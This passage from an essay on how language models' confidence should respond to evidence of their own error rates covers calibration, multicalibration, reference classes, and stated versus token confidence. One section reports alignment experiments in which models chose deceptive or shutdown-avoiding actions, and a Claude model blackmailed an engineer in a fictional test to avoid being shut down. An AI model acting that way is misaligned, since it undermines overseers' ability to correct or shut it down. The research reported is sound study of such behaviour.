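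The model inside the system isn't a level-splitter either, since that would require an opinion about whether its evidence supports its answer. Roush's account of self-doubt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, also requires more than inflated confidence. The person must be fairly sure what her own confidence is, and must think it at least 50% likely that the objective probability of such claims is different. The contract model, with its confidence of 0.95, is overconfident but not akratic, because it need not have any information about the 40 earlier answers. The situation is similar in a hospital where a pharmacist rechecks every dose that a tired resident prescribes. Anya can remain sure of her dose without any inner conflict, and the hospital's procedure is consistent too, because it treats her answer as a reading that needs to be checked.

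This changes if the developer also shows the record to the model. If the model then judged a probability of 0.95 unjustified but kept it, it would be akratic, even if the external correction still gave users a sensible 0.75.

### Putting the correction into the weights

A developer can easily move a temperature inside the model. Guo and colleagues implement it as one extra multiplication just before the network computes its probabilities. Dividing the final layer's weights by 2.68 has the same effect, because it divides every score by 2.68. The model's token confidence in "yes" would then be 0.75 by any measurement. (Its other text would also become more random, which makes this change unsuitable for a model that writes prose.) Yet all the internal states before the last step are the same as they were with a separate correction. It seems unlikely that merging two multiplications changed the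 model's belief about the contract, so a token confidence of 0.75 is not enough to show that the model itself has become less sure.

Training can change much more of a model than its last step. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adjusts the model and the calibration parameters together, with one objective that discourages overconfidence and another that preserves the model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Pretraining does something similar if Nakkiran and colleagues are right. Such training can take a question's content into account, so it could lower confidence more for contract law than for tax law. That could change how answers rank, which a single temperature cannot do. In Christensen's terms, this training makes the model a better thermometer, instead of treating it as a thermometer whose readings need a separate correction.

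Once training has lowered the model's confidence to 0.75, the old record no longer describes the model. A developer who kept using the temperature of 2.68 would lower 0.75 to 0.60 and make the model underconfident, so the developer has to recalculate the correction from new answers.

Neither method makes the model respond to evidence about its own reliability the way Anton does when Sam tells him about the mushrooms. The trained model's 0.75 results from its past errors, but the model may have no information about them, and its confidence would stay at 0.75 even if later checks showed that 90% of such answers were right. Roush's rule for revising beliefs, Re-Cal, requires a person's confidence to change with what she learns about her calibration curve. One could test whether a model does this by putting different records of its accuracy in its prompt. If its token confidence in "yes" fell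 from 0.95 to about 0.75 when the prompt reported 30 right answers out of 40, and to about 0.90 when it reported 36, the model would be adjusting its own confidence, which the developer otherwise does.

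## When a domain's error rate adds to a model's confidence

A developer often knows a model's error rate for a whole domain, such as 30% on legal questions, but not how often the model is right at a given confidence, such as 30 times out of 40 at a token confidence of 0.95. Lowering the model's confidence in every legal answer because of the 30% error rate could count the same weakness twice, since its confidence may already be lower on the questions it tends to get wrong.

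### Two models with the same error rate

The domain's error rate matters only if the model's confidence doesn't screen it off. One piece of information screens off another if the second no longer changes the probability in question once we know the first. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) takes the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and illustrates it with a detective. Fingerprints at the scene are evidence against a suspect because they suggest she was there. If the detective already knows she was there when the crime took place, her fingerprints are no further evidence against her.

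For a model's legal answers, the condition is

P(right | confidence = *c*, domain = law) = *c*

If this holds at every level of confidence, law's error rate gives the model no reason to change its confidence. If it fails at some level, the model's confidence there should equal the probability on the left, unless the model has more specific information.

Screening off requires only that, given the model's confidence, the probability of a correct answer be the same whether or not the domain is known. A model that was right 75% of the time in every domain when its confidence was 0.95 would meet this requirement. It should still lower its confidence to 0.75, but its general record would justify that, and learning that a question was about law would not change the figure further.

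Consider two models that are each right on 70 of 100 legal answers. Model A is the one from the contract example, and we again suppose its other 60 answers had a token confidence of 0.80.

| Legal answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 answers at 0.95 | 30 right (75%) | 38 right (95%) |
| Other 60 answers | 40 right (67%), at 0.80 | 32 right (53%), at 0.53 |
| Average confidence | 0.86 | 0.70 |

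Model A should lower its confidence about the contract clause to 0.75, but Model B should stay at 0.95. If Model B dropped to 0.70 because 30% of its legal answers are wrong, its average squared error on the 40 answers at 0.95 would rise from 0.0475 to 0.11. The drop would also waste money if a lawyer's check costs 10 and an uncaught mistake costs 100, because checking those 40 answers would cost 400 and catch two mistakes that would have cost 200. For Model A, the same checks would catch ten mistakes that would have cost 1,000.

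The error rate alone doesn't distinguish these models, but comparing it with average confidence helps. Model A's average confidence is 0.86 and only 70% of its answers are right, so it must be overconfident somewhere. Someone who knew only those two figures could subtract 0.16 from each of its legal confidences. That would give 0.79 for the contract clause, fairly close to 0.75, and the same method would leave Model B almost unchanged. The method can fail, though. A model with Model A's right answers and Model B's confidences would also have an average confidence of 0.70, but it would be overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.53.

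### Errors that cancel out

Model A could be badly overconfident in law and still look well calibrated overall. Suppose it also gave 200 geography answers at 0.95 confidence, and 198 were right. Across both subjects, 228 of its 240 answers at that level were right, exactly 95%. A correction fitted to all 240 answers would leave 0.95 unchanged, even though one in four of the legal answers was wrong.

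Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give a similar example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. They recommend multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups at once:

P(right | confidence = *c*, group = *g*) = *c*, for every level *c* and every group *g*

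This is the screening condition for law, extended to every group on a list. The groups can overlap. The question about the contract clause might belong to "law", "yes-or-no questions" and "questions about employment", so a developer can't simply fit a separate correction to each group, because a change made for one group may upset another. The standard algorithm works in steps:

1. Round every confidence to a fixed set of levels.
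2. For each combination of group and level, find the gap between confidence and the share of right answers. Square the gap and multiply it by the combination's share of all answers.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and shift its confidence to the share of right answers.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is small enough.

With Model A and the groups "law" and "geography", the algorithm would first lower 0.95 to 0.75 in law. It would later raise 0.95 to 0.99 in geography if the developer had asked for enough precision.

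### How much the subject adds

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) measured how much information a question's topic adds to a confidence score. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons in writing, two sets of exam questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA). They then corrected each answer's initial confidence score using different information. The table shows the average squared error on new answers.

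| Correction based on | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Confidence and topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Confidence and reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| All three | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using the topic reduced the error on all four sets, so the topic added information that the model's confidence did not capture. The "reasoning" groups came from questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. On three of the sets, these groups reduced the error more than topics did, and adding topics to them made almost no difference. A topic may therefore matter mostly because the model reasons with less certainty about some topics than others. A developer who can read the reasoning may have little use for the topic's error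 rate.

Even when a model's confidence is known, the subject of a question can help predict whether the model is right, partly because confidence changes too little with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025 by asking them to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. If law is harder than most subjects, its error rate is evidence of a difficulty that the model's confidence only partly reflects.

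A small model's calibration can differ widely between subjects. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports that Gemma 2-2B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.082 on science exam questions and 0.549 on math word problems.

Larger models also have trouble in law. Demir ran a pilot with GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 questions about the holdings of court cases. When none of the options was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91. Its ECE was 0.29. Models differ so much that a single figure for "AI in law" would be misleading. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often three assistants reached wrong legal conclusions with high confidence. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

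Discrimination varies by subject too. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected answers and stated confidences from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions sorted into six subject groups. The average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects, at 0.750, and lowest for formal reasoning, at 0.655. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed only part of the test, had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance. When a model's confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones in a subject, the best estimate of the probability that each answer is right is roughly the model's overall accuracy in that subject, so the error rate should replace the model's confidence.

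### Law, case law or this court

The question about the contract clause belongs to many classes, and the model may have a different record in each. This is the reference-class problem. Suppose the clause's enforceability depends on one court's case law, and the model's 40 legal answers at 0.95 confidence divide as shown below. We now treat the counts as a small sample, not as the model's true long-run rates.

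| Class of question | Right at 0.95 | Share right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All law | 30 of 40 | 75% | 59% to 87% |
| Case law | 17 of 20 | 85% | 62% to 97% |
| Case law from this court | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% |

The usual advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A narrower class can reveal errors that a wider one hides. For example, Fedorova and colleagues looked at computer-security answers whose confidence, after correction by topic, was between 70% and 80%. Confidence averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the model seemed well calibrated. But when its reasoning included several plausible answers, the model was right only 50.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the rest.

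The narrowest class contains only the question being asked. The model's answer is either right or wrong, so its success rate is 0 or 1, and nobody can know which without knowing the correct answer. A useful class therefore has to include other questions, which means ignoring some differences between them.

Subject labels may not be the best way to group questions. Cacioli found that how well models' confidence worked was no more closely related between subjects in the same group than between subjects in different groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, derived the groups from the data instead. They trained a network to place questions close together when a model's confidence was wrong in the same direction on them, then averaged the errors of neighboring questions. They tested 12 models, none of them fine-tuned, on four datasets, giving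 48 combinations. In 18 of these, the worst-calibrated group had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the dataset as a whole, and it contained 41% of the test questions on average.

In law, a useful group of questions might cut across the usual subjects. In one case from *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, Meta AI rated its confidence 10 out of 10 but missed that an earlier ruling had been recalled. For such mistakes, "questions on which the courts have recently changed their position" could be a better group than "contract law", but someone would have to think of it or have enough data to find it.

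The choice also depends on what the confidence is for. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups that help predict errors from groups that matter for outside reasons, such as medicine, where mistakes can hurt people. They prove that, with algorithms like the one above, adding groups can reduce the average squared error only if the new groups provide information about the model's mistakes that the existing groups don't. A hospital may insist on calibration for medical questions even if this doesn't improve predictions overall.

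### Classes with few cases

Even large tests have few cases in narrow categories. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from a prediction market. The model correctly answered 75.9% of the 83 sports questions and all three questions in the "social" category. A model guessing at random on three yes-or-no questions would get all three right one time in eight. Cacioli used 1,500 questions, but half of his 198 combinations of model and subject group contained 20 errors or fewer, and 28 contained fewer than ten.

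Multicalibration makes this problem worse because it also divides each group by confidence. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the algorithm can then fit chance patterns in a handful of answers. One of their remedies is to correct all of a group's answers at or below a given confidence together, so that each correction uses more data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalized their network for making neighborhoods too small, because it could otherwise have reached a trivial solution by putting every question in its own neighborhood.

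Another common remedy is to combine narrow and wide classes. We could estimate the rate for case law as if the model had answered ten more such questions and got 75% of them right, its rate for law generally. That gives (17 + 7.5) / 30, or about 0.82. Doing the same for this court, with ten extra cases at 0.82, gives about 0.71, compared with 0.33 from its three cases alone. The number ten is arbitrary. With records from many courts, a developer could estimate how much courts really differ, and would give the wider class less weight if they differed a lot.

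People face the reference-class problem too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's calibration curves vary with professional skills and particular circumstances. A model can build up a much longer record than a person, but one small court may never produce many cases.

### Do judgments screen evidence?

Weatherson examines a different kind of screening, the principle that judgments screen evidence. Under this principle, once someone has judged a question on the basis of some evidence, her judgment screens off that evidence. If a model read the contract clause and concluded "yes", its conclusion would count as evidence and the clause's wording would add nothing further. The principle explains how someone can treat her own judgment as evidence without counting the original evidence twice. Weatherson thinks that Elga's view of disagreement and Christensen's view of higher-order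 evidence both depend on it, and he argues that it is false.

The screening condition for law doesn't depend on Weatherson's principle that a judgment screens off the evidence behind it. The condition is that confidence screens off the domain, which we can check by counting right answers. Model B's confidence screens off law's error rate but not the wording of the contracts, since a lawyer who read them might find the two mistakes among the 40 answers it gave at 0.95 confidence. Even if judgments did screen off evidence, Model A would still need its record in law to know how likely its "yes" was to be right.

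One of Weatherson's objections is that the principle leads to a regress. If a judgment replaces the evidence, then a new judgment based on that judgment should replace it in turn, and so on, until no evidence is left. A defender could reply that a rational judgment is one that stays the same when the person takes into account that she has made it. Weatherson answers with a baseball forecaster who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When his confidence that a team will win is *x*, the rational confidence is

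*y* = *x* + sin(2π*x*) / 50

At 0.75, for example, the rational confidence is 0.73. The two are equal only at 0, 0.5 and 1, so the defender's reply would restrict him to those three levels of confidence. That is absurd when he knows that the stronger team usually wins but sometimes loses.

The forecaster can avoid this by correcting his confidence only once, from 0.75 to 0.73, just as the contract model needs only one correction, from 0.95 to 0.75. Weatherson sees no good reason to correct the original judgment and then leave the correction alone, but a record of how often the corrected forecasts come true can provide one.

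Weatherson's other main objection involves Helen, a doctor 12 hours into a shift, when doctors are typically too cautious. Helen thinks a drug is probably right for her patient, but the symptoms leave a realistic chance that it would do harm, which further tests would rule out. If her judgment screened off the medical evidence, she could rely only on that judgment and the fact that tired doctors are too cautious. She should then become more confident and prescribe the drug without the tests, which Weatherson considers terrible medical practice.

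This is a good objection to ignoring the symptoms, but it doesn't show that Helen should ignore error records. The fact about tired doctors covers all their diagnoses, but her patient is in a narrower group for whom the drug might be dangerous. To justify skipping the tests, she would need a record of how often the drug harmed patients with these symptoms when tired doctors thought it was probably right.

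## Training text about earlier models' errors

A new model has no error record until someone tests it, but its training text contains a lot about other models' errors. News stories, papers and forum posts repeatedly describe language models as "hallucinating", or stating falsehoods as fact. This text predates the model, so nearly all of it is about earlier models. Does this text give the new model any reason to doubt its own answers?

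An earlier model's record counts against a new one only to the extent that they tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, Anya's bad nights would give a colleague reason to doubt his own calculation only if he resembled her, for example because he had slept as little and had learned to work out doses from the same teacher. Models from one developer often share training text and methods, but the developer may also have changed the training to prevent the old mistakes.

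The sentence "language models hallucinate" is much weaker evidence than a model's track record, because it gives no error rate. Similarly, "ticks carry Lyme disease" is true even though most ticks don't carry it. Published errors also aren't a random sample, since a lawyer's citation makes the news if the case is invented but not if it is real.

### How much current models differ

Jackson, Keating and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law. The models can't search for answers, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test's "hallucination rate" is

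incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate leaves out questions the model got right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the current version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon didn't have the right answer, it almost always declined or gave a partial one. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess, although models may have given some of the wrong answers with high token confidence.

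The rate differs from the probability that a given answer is wrong. On the original version of the test, Jackson and colleagues found a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But GPT-5 got 39% of all the questions right and Haiku only 16%. Excluding partially correct answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. On the current version, the same calculation gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These percentages are the relevant ones for deciding how far a model should trust an answer it has already given.

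A direct predecessor's record can also go out of date quickly. The first row of the table comes from a September announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Older model | Newer model | Change in hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 92% to 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 50% to 59% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% to 11% |

GPT-6 Astra has two slightly different rates because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October, removing those that had become too easy or were public and adding new ones. The change had little effect on GPT-6 Astra's rate but a large effect on Gemini 4 Argon's, which was 15% on the old questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). So even a model's own rate may not apply to other questions.

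Knowing a model's developer helps somewhat in estimating its rate. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released together with GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 55%, 4 points lower than Astra's, while Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 55 points apart. But the largest change in the table is between two OpenAI models. A rate reported only for "language models" would reveal very little about a new model's own rate.

### Weighing a predecessor's record

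Suppose a predecessor got 40 of 100 test questions wrong, and the new model then gets 20 of 200 similar questions wrong. If the old record counts in full, the estimate of the new model's error rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%. If it counts as only ten cases, four of them errors, the estimate is 24 out of 210, or about 11%. The new model's own results give 10%. In general, if each old case counts for a fraction *w* of a new one, the estimate is

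(20 + 40*w*) / (200 + 100*w*)

The next table shows how the estimate changes as testing goes on, assuming that the new model gets 10% of the questions wrong throughout.

| New model's questions so far | Old record in full | Old record as ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 37% | 25% |
| 50 | 30% | 15% |
| 200 | 20% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 10% |

Before a new model is tested, the record of earlier models' errors is the only evidence about its reliability, so discounting that record makes no difference. Once testing starts, a heavier discount means the new model's own results outweigh the record sooner.

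How much to discount the old record depends on how much error rates change from one model to the next. An error rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points if it comes from 100 cases and 15 points if it comes from ten. Counting the old record in full assumes that the new model has the same underlying rate as its predecessor, while counting it as ten cases assumes that rates typically change by about 15 points. The three changes in the hallucination rate above have a root mean square of about 25 points. If error rates varied that much, the old record should count as only three or four cases. But three changes are too few to establish how much rates typically change, and hallucination rates may differ from error rates in how much they vary.

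Starting at 40% also ignores progress. In November 2025, the highest accuracy on the test was 39%. By October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% on the harder current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A new model has good reason to expect to answer more questions correctly than its predecessor, but the table of hallucination rates gives it less reason to expect to guess less often.

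In the contract example, we first assumed that the model's true long-run accuracy at a token confidence of 0.95 is 75%. If so, a predecessor's record adds nothing. If the 30 right answers out of 40 are only a sample, the predecessor's record can add a little. Suppose the predecessor was right 60% of the time at 0.95. Counting its record as ten more cases, six of them right, gives 36 out of 50, or 72%. Even this small adjustment assumes that a token confidence of 0.95 means about the same thing in both models, which is doubtful if they were trained differently.

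### Experiments on training text about AI

Text about other AI systems can change what a model does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was invented articles, stories and papers in which AI systems behaved badly or well. Each model was given thousands of scenarios with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

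| Training text | Scenarios the added text covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI behaved slightly worse in the scenarios the text covered, whereas a person who reads that people in her position often lie might resolve to be more careful. This is a reason to doubt that text about hallucination works as a warning. Text about models that confidently invent court cases might similarly make a new model more likely to invent one, by teaching it that this is how AI assistants answer. But fine-tuning can change the result. Once all four models had received the same fine-tuning, the one trained on extra text about bad behavior chose misaligned actions less often than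 the one trained on ordinary text.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, got similar results from much less text. They trained a Claude model on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AI systems. In a fictional test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

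They also found that a model can learn a description without fully applying it to itself. The trained model gave different answers to questions about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap. A model might therefore learn that language models hallucinate, and say so when asked about them, without using this fact when it estimates whether its own answer is right.

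Neither experiment measured confidence in factual answers, so neither directly tests whether text about hallucination makes a model less confident. A direct test could train two copies of a model on text that differs only in the error rate it gives for earlier models, say 10% and 40%. If the copy trained on the 40% figure were less confident but equally accurate, the text would have worked as a warning. If that copy also made more mistakes, it would also have been imitating the earlier models to some extent.

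### Do models underestimate themselves?

When models predict their own success in tests, they mostly overestimate their abilities, whereas we might expect them to underestimate their abilities if inherited text had made them much too humble. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of completing a task. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

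*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the same tendency by having models choose between solving a math problem and delegating it. It gave 490 problems, ranging from school exercises to competition questions, to models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. The models had to choose before attempting each problem. They chose to solve more problems than they got right, and some chose to solve nearly all of them.

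The inherited text may still have an effect despite these results, because the models might have been even more overconfident without it. The results do make too much humility seem a smaller danger for current models than too little. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found underconfidence on easy tests, where a general warning about hallucination would lower confidence that was already too low.

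Models don't reliably learn even from their own failures. When Barkan and colleagues included models' earlier failures in the prompt, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, but others did not. A model's general knowledge of its abilities also has limited use, and a remark about language models in general is even less specific. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill at a task was a poor guide to how well it did, and that its performance varied widely even among tasks from the same dataset.

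### Before and after the first tests

The best argument for heeding a predecessor's record is that a new model may have no other warning of its own errors. Suppose again that a lawyer's check costs 10 and an uncaught mistake costs 100, and that the new model has not yet answered any legal questions. If it is wrong 40% of the time, like its predecessor, skipping the check costs an average of 30 more per answer than buying it. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, buying the check wastes an average of 5 per answer. The check is therefore worth buying if the chance that the model is as bad as its predecessor is more than one in seven. The model would need strong evidence of improvement to put the chance below that.

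Once a model has its own results, continuing to count earlier models' errors in full can lead to wasteful checking. Suppose checking an answer costs 15, a mistake costs 100, and the model has got 20 of 200 questions wrong. Counting the old record in full might give an estimated error rate of 20%, which makes the check seem worthwhile, while giving it less weight might give 11%, which does not. If the true error rate is 10%, checking 100 answers costs 1,500 and prevents mistakes that would have cost about 1,000.

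The model can't make this correction by itself, because the 200 results came after its training. Its weights still reflect the old text, so the developer has to put the new record in the prompt or train the model further. The same text may also be in the next model's training data, where the 92% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could appear long after OpenAI replaced that model.

A model can write "language models often hallucinate" and keep a token confidence of 0.95 without being akratic. The sentence is about language models in general, and the model may have good evidence that it is more reliable than most of them.

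## When stated confidence and token confidence disagree

In the contract example, 0.95 is the model's token confidence. Suppose someone shows the model its answer and asks how likely it is to be right, and it outputs 0.70. The same network produced both numbers, and both seem to measure its confidence that the clause is enforceable. If 0.70 reflects a judgment that 0.95 is too high, the model may be akratic. But the two numbers may measure different things.

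### Stated confidence and the choice to commit

Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence tells us more about whether its answer is right or about whether the model will stand by it. The experiment had three steps, each with its own prompt:

1. The model answers a question, without knowing that a choice will follow.
2. The model sees the question and its answer, and rates its confidence by picking one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate run, it gives a number from 0 to 100.
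3. The model sees the question and its answer again, but not its rating. It either commits to the answer, which then goes to an imaginary user, or abstains, in which case the user gets "I don't know".

Four models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, giving eight combinations of model and question set. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The table shows how well each measure ranked right answers above wrong ones, and how much better it ranked answers the model would commit to above answers it would withhold.

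| Measure | AUROC for being right | Median gain for the choice to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Stated confidence, labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, numbers | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |

Token confidence predicted whether an answer was right better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would abstain than whether its answer was right. The decision to abstain was still somewhat related to correctness, since in all eight combinations the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

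A gap like this can arise even if stated confidence accurately estimates the chance of being right. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 0.9, of which 45 are right, and another 50 at 0.6, of which 30 are right. It commits to every answer it rated 0.9 and withholds the others. Its ratings are perfectly calibrated, and they predict which answers it commits to with an AUROC of 1. They predict which answers are right with an AUROC of only 0.70, because 5 of the answers rated 0.9 are wrong and 30 of those rated 0.6 are right.

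### What token confidence leaves unexplained

To deal with this possibility, Kumaran used regression to remove the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. The regression line gives the expected rating at each level of token confidence, and the residual is the actual rating minus the expected one. If the contract model usually rated its answers 0.85 when its token confidence was 0.95, a rating of 0.70 would have a residual of −0.15. The same procedure in reverse gives the part of token confidence that stated confidence doesn't predict. The table shows average AUROCs for the ratings that used labels.

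| Residual | For the choice to commit | For being right |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Token confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The residual part of stated confidence helped predict whether the model would commit, but not whether it was right. Allowing for the difficulty of each question made almost no difference. The two residuals predicted the choice about equally well, since chance could explain the difference between 0.66 and 0.63. They differed in predicting correctness, where stated confidence added almost nothing to token confidence for these models. A developer who wants to know how likely the contract answer is to be right should therefore correct the token confidence of 0.95 using the error record and largely ignore the stated confidence of 0.70.

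Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that has little to do with the evidence for the answer. A less surprising explanation also fits the results. Kumaran's argument depends on any error in a rating being random noise that disappears before the model makes its choice. But suppose a familiar name among the options makes a model overrate its answer. The name could have the same effect when the model decides whether to commit. The residual would then predict the choice but not correctness, even though the model was estimating its chance of being right both times and making the same mistake. These four models also ran without random sampling, which makes a repeated mistake more likely. Kumaran grants that a poor estimate of being right can still count as confidence, so the two explanations may differ less than they seem to.

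### Models that reason before answering

The same experiment with four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, used four sets of questions, some of them extremely hard. Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median gap of 0.16.

Token confidence, however, lost its advantage. Stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure both. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, its written reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the answer's tokens have a probability close to 1 whether the reasoning was good or bad. Reading the probabilities slightly earlier, when the model had written 95% of its reasoning, didn't fully solve the problem. If the contract model had reasoned before answering, its 0.95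 might mean little more than that its reasoning had concluded "yes". The advice to ignore the 0.70 therefore applies only to models that answer directly.

The choice in these experiments was also rather artificial. Nobody would read the answers, and mistakes had no consequences (models told the penalty for a wrong answer often fail to abstain when they should). The usual prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and advised the model to be cautious. Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness remained.

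### Internal confidence and abstention

An earlier experiment provides better evidence that a model's internal confidence affects what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's token confidence in the first round, after temperature scaling, was by far the best predictor of whether it abstained in the second. Question difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction. The abstention rate fell gradually as confidence rose, passing 50% at a confidence of about 0.77. On the fitted curve, a model with a confidence of 0.75, the contract model's corrected figure, would abstain about 52% of the time, and one at 0.95 about 30% of the time. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, but its accuracy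 on those it answered rose only from 64% to 69%.

Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to test whether confidence causes abstention. This method adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs. They computed the pattern by subtracting Gemma 3's average state on low-confidence questions from its average state on high-confidence ones. Gemma 3 abstained on 66.5% of new questions under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. In the high-confidence case, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54%.

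This effect is large, but the way they chose the questions makes it less surprising. They sorted questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for the abstain option. The pattern may therefore partly represent abstaining itself, in which case adding it would naturally make a model abstain.

In the later study, Kumaran avoided this problem by examining Gemma 4's internal state just after its answer, before the prompt about committing. A probe trained on that state predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns. A probe for the later choice reached only 0.68 at the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had an answer, so most of the information about whether it would commit appeared once it had one.

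Kumaran then built a steering pattern from answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed whatever it shared with a similar pattern for token confidence. Steering Gemma 4 toward low stated confidence made it abstain more often on 200 other questions. Steering it toward high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already seldom abstained. The pattern specific to token confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so at least two partly separate signals influence whether Gemma 4 answers or abstains. This result comes from one model because the two patterns overlapped too much to separate in Gemma 3.

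A model's internal state may also contain information about its mistakes that its self-assessment lacks. Agolli cites Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained probes to detect errors from models' internal states at the words of their answers. For one model on one dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when they asked the model whether its answer was true. But their probes worked poorly on new datasets, and Sarfati and colleagues' probe discriminated no better than their forecasting model's stated confidence.

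Direct tests of introspection also give reason to doubt that models report their internal states accurately. Jack Lindsey (2025), whose work Agolli also cites, inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's state and asked the model about that state. Even under the best conditions, the most capable models succeeded in only about 20% of trials. Noticing an inserted concept is a different task from judging one's own confidence, so we can't infer from this how often a rating such as 0.70 misdescribes the state behind it. But the low success rate makes it risky to assume that the rating reports the token confidence of 0.95 or expresses an opinion about it.

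### Whether models have degrees of belief

If neither a model's stated confidence nor its token confidence is a degree of belief (a credence), a gap between them can't be a conflict of beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who describe a model as 75% confident usually mean it literally. Developers who want an honest model want to know how sure it really is, and a well-calibrated number wouldn't tell them that if the model had produced it by imitating a careful expert. So if models have no credences, such descriptions are false.

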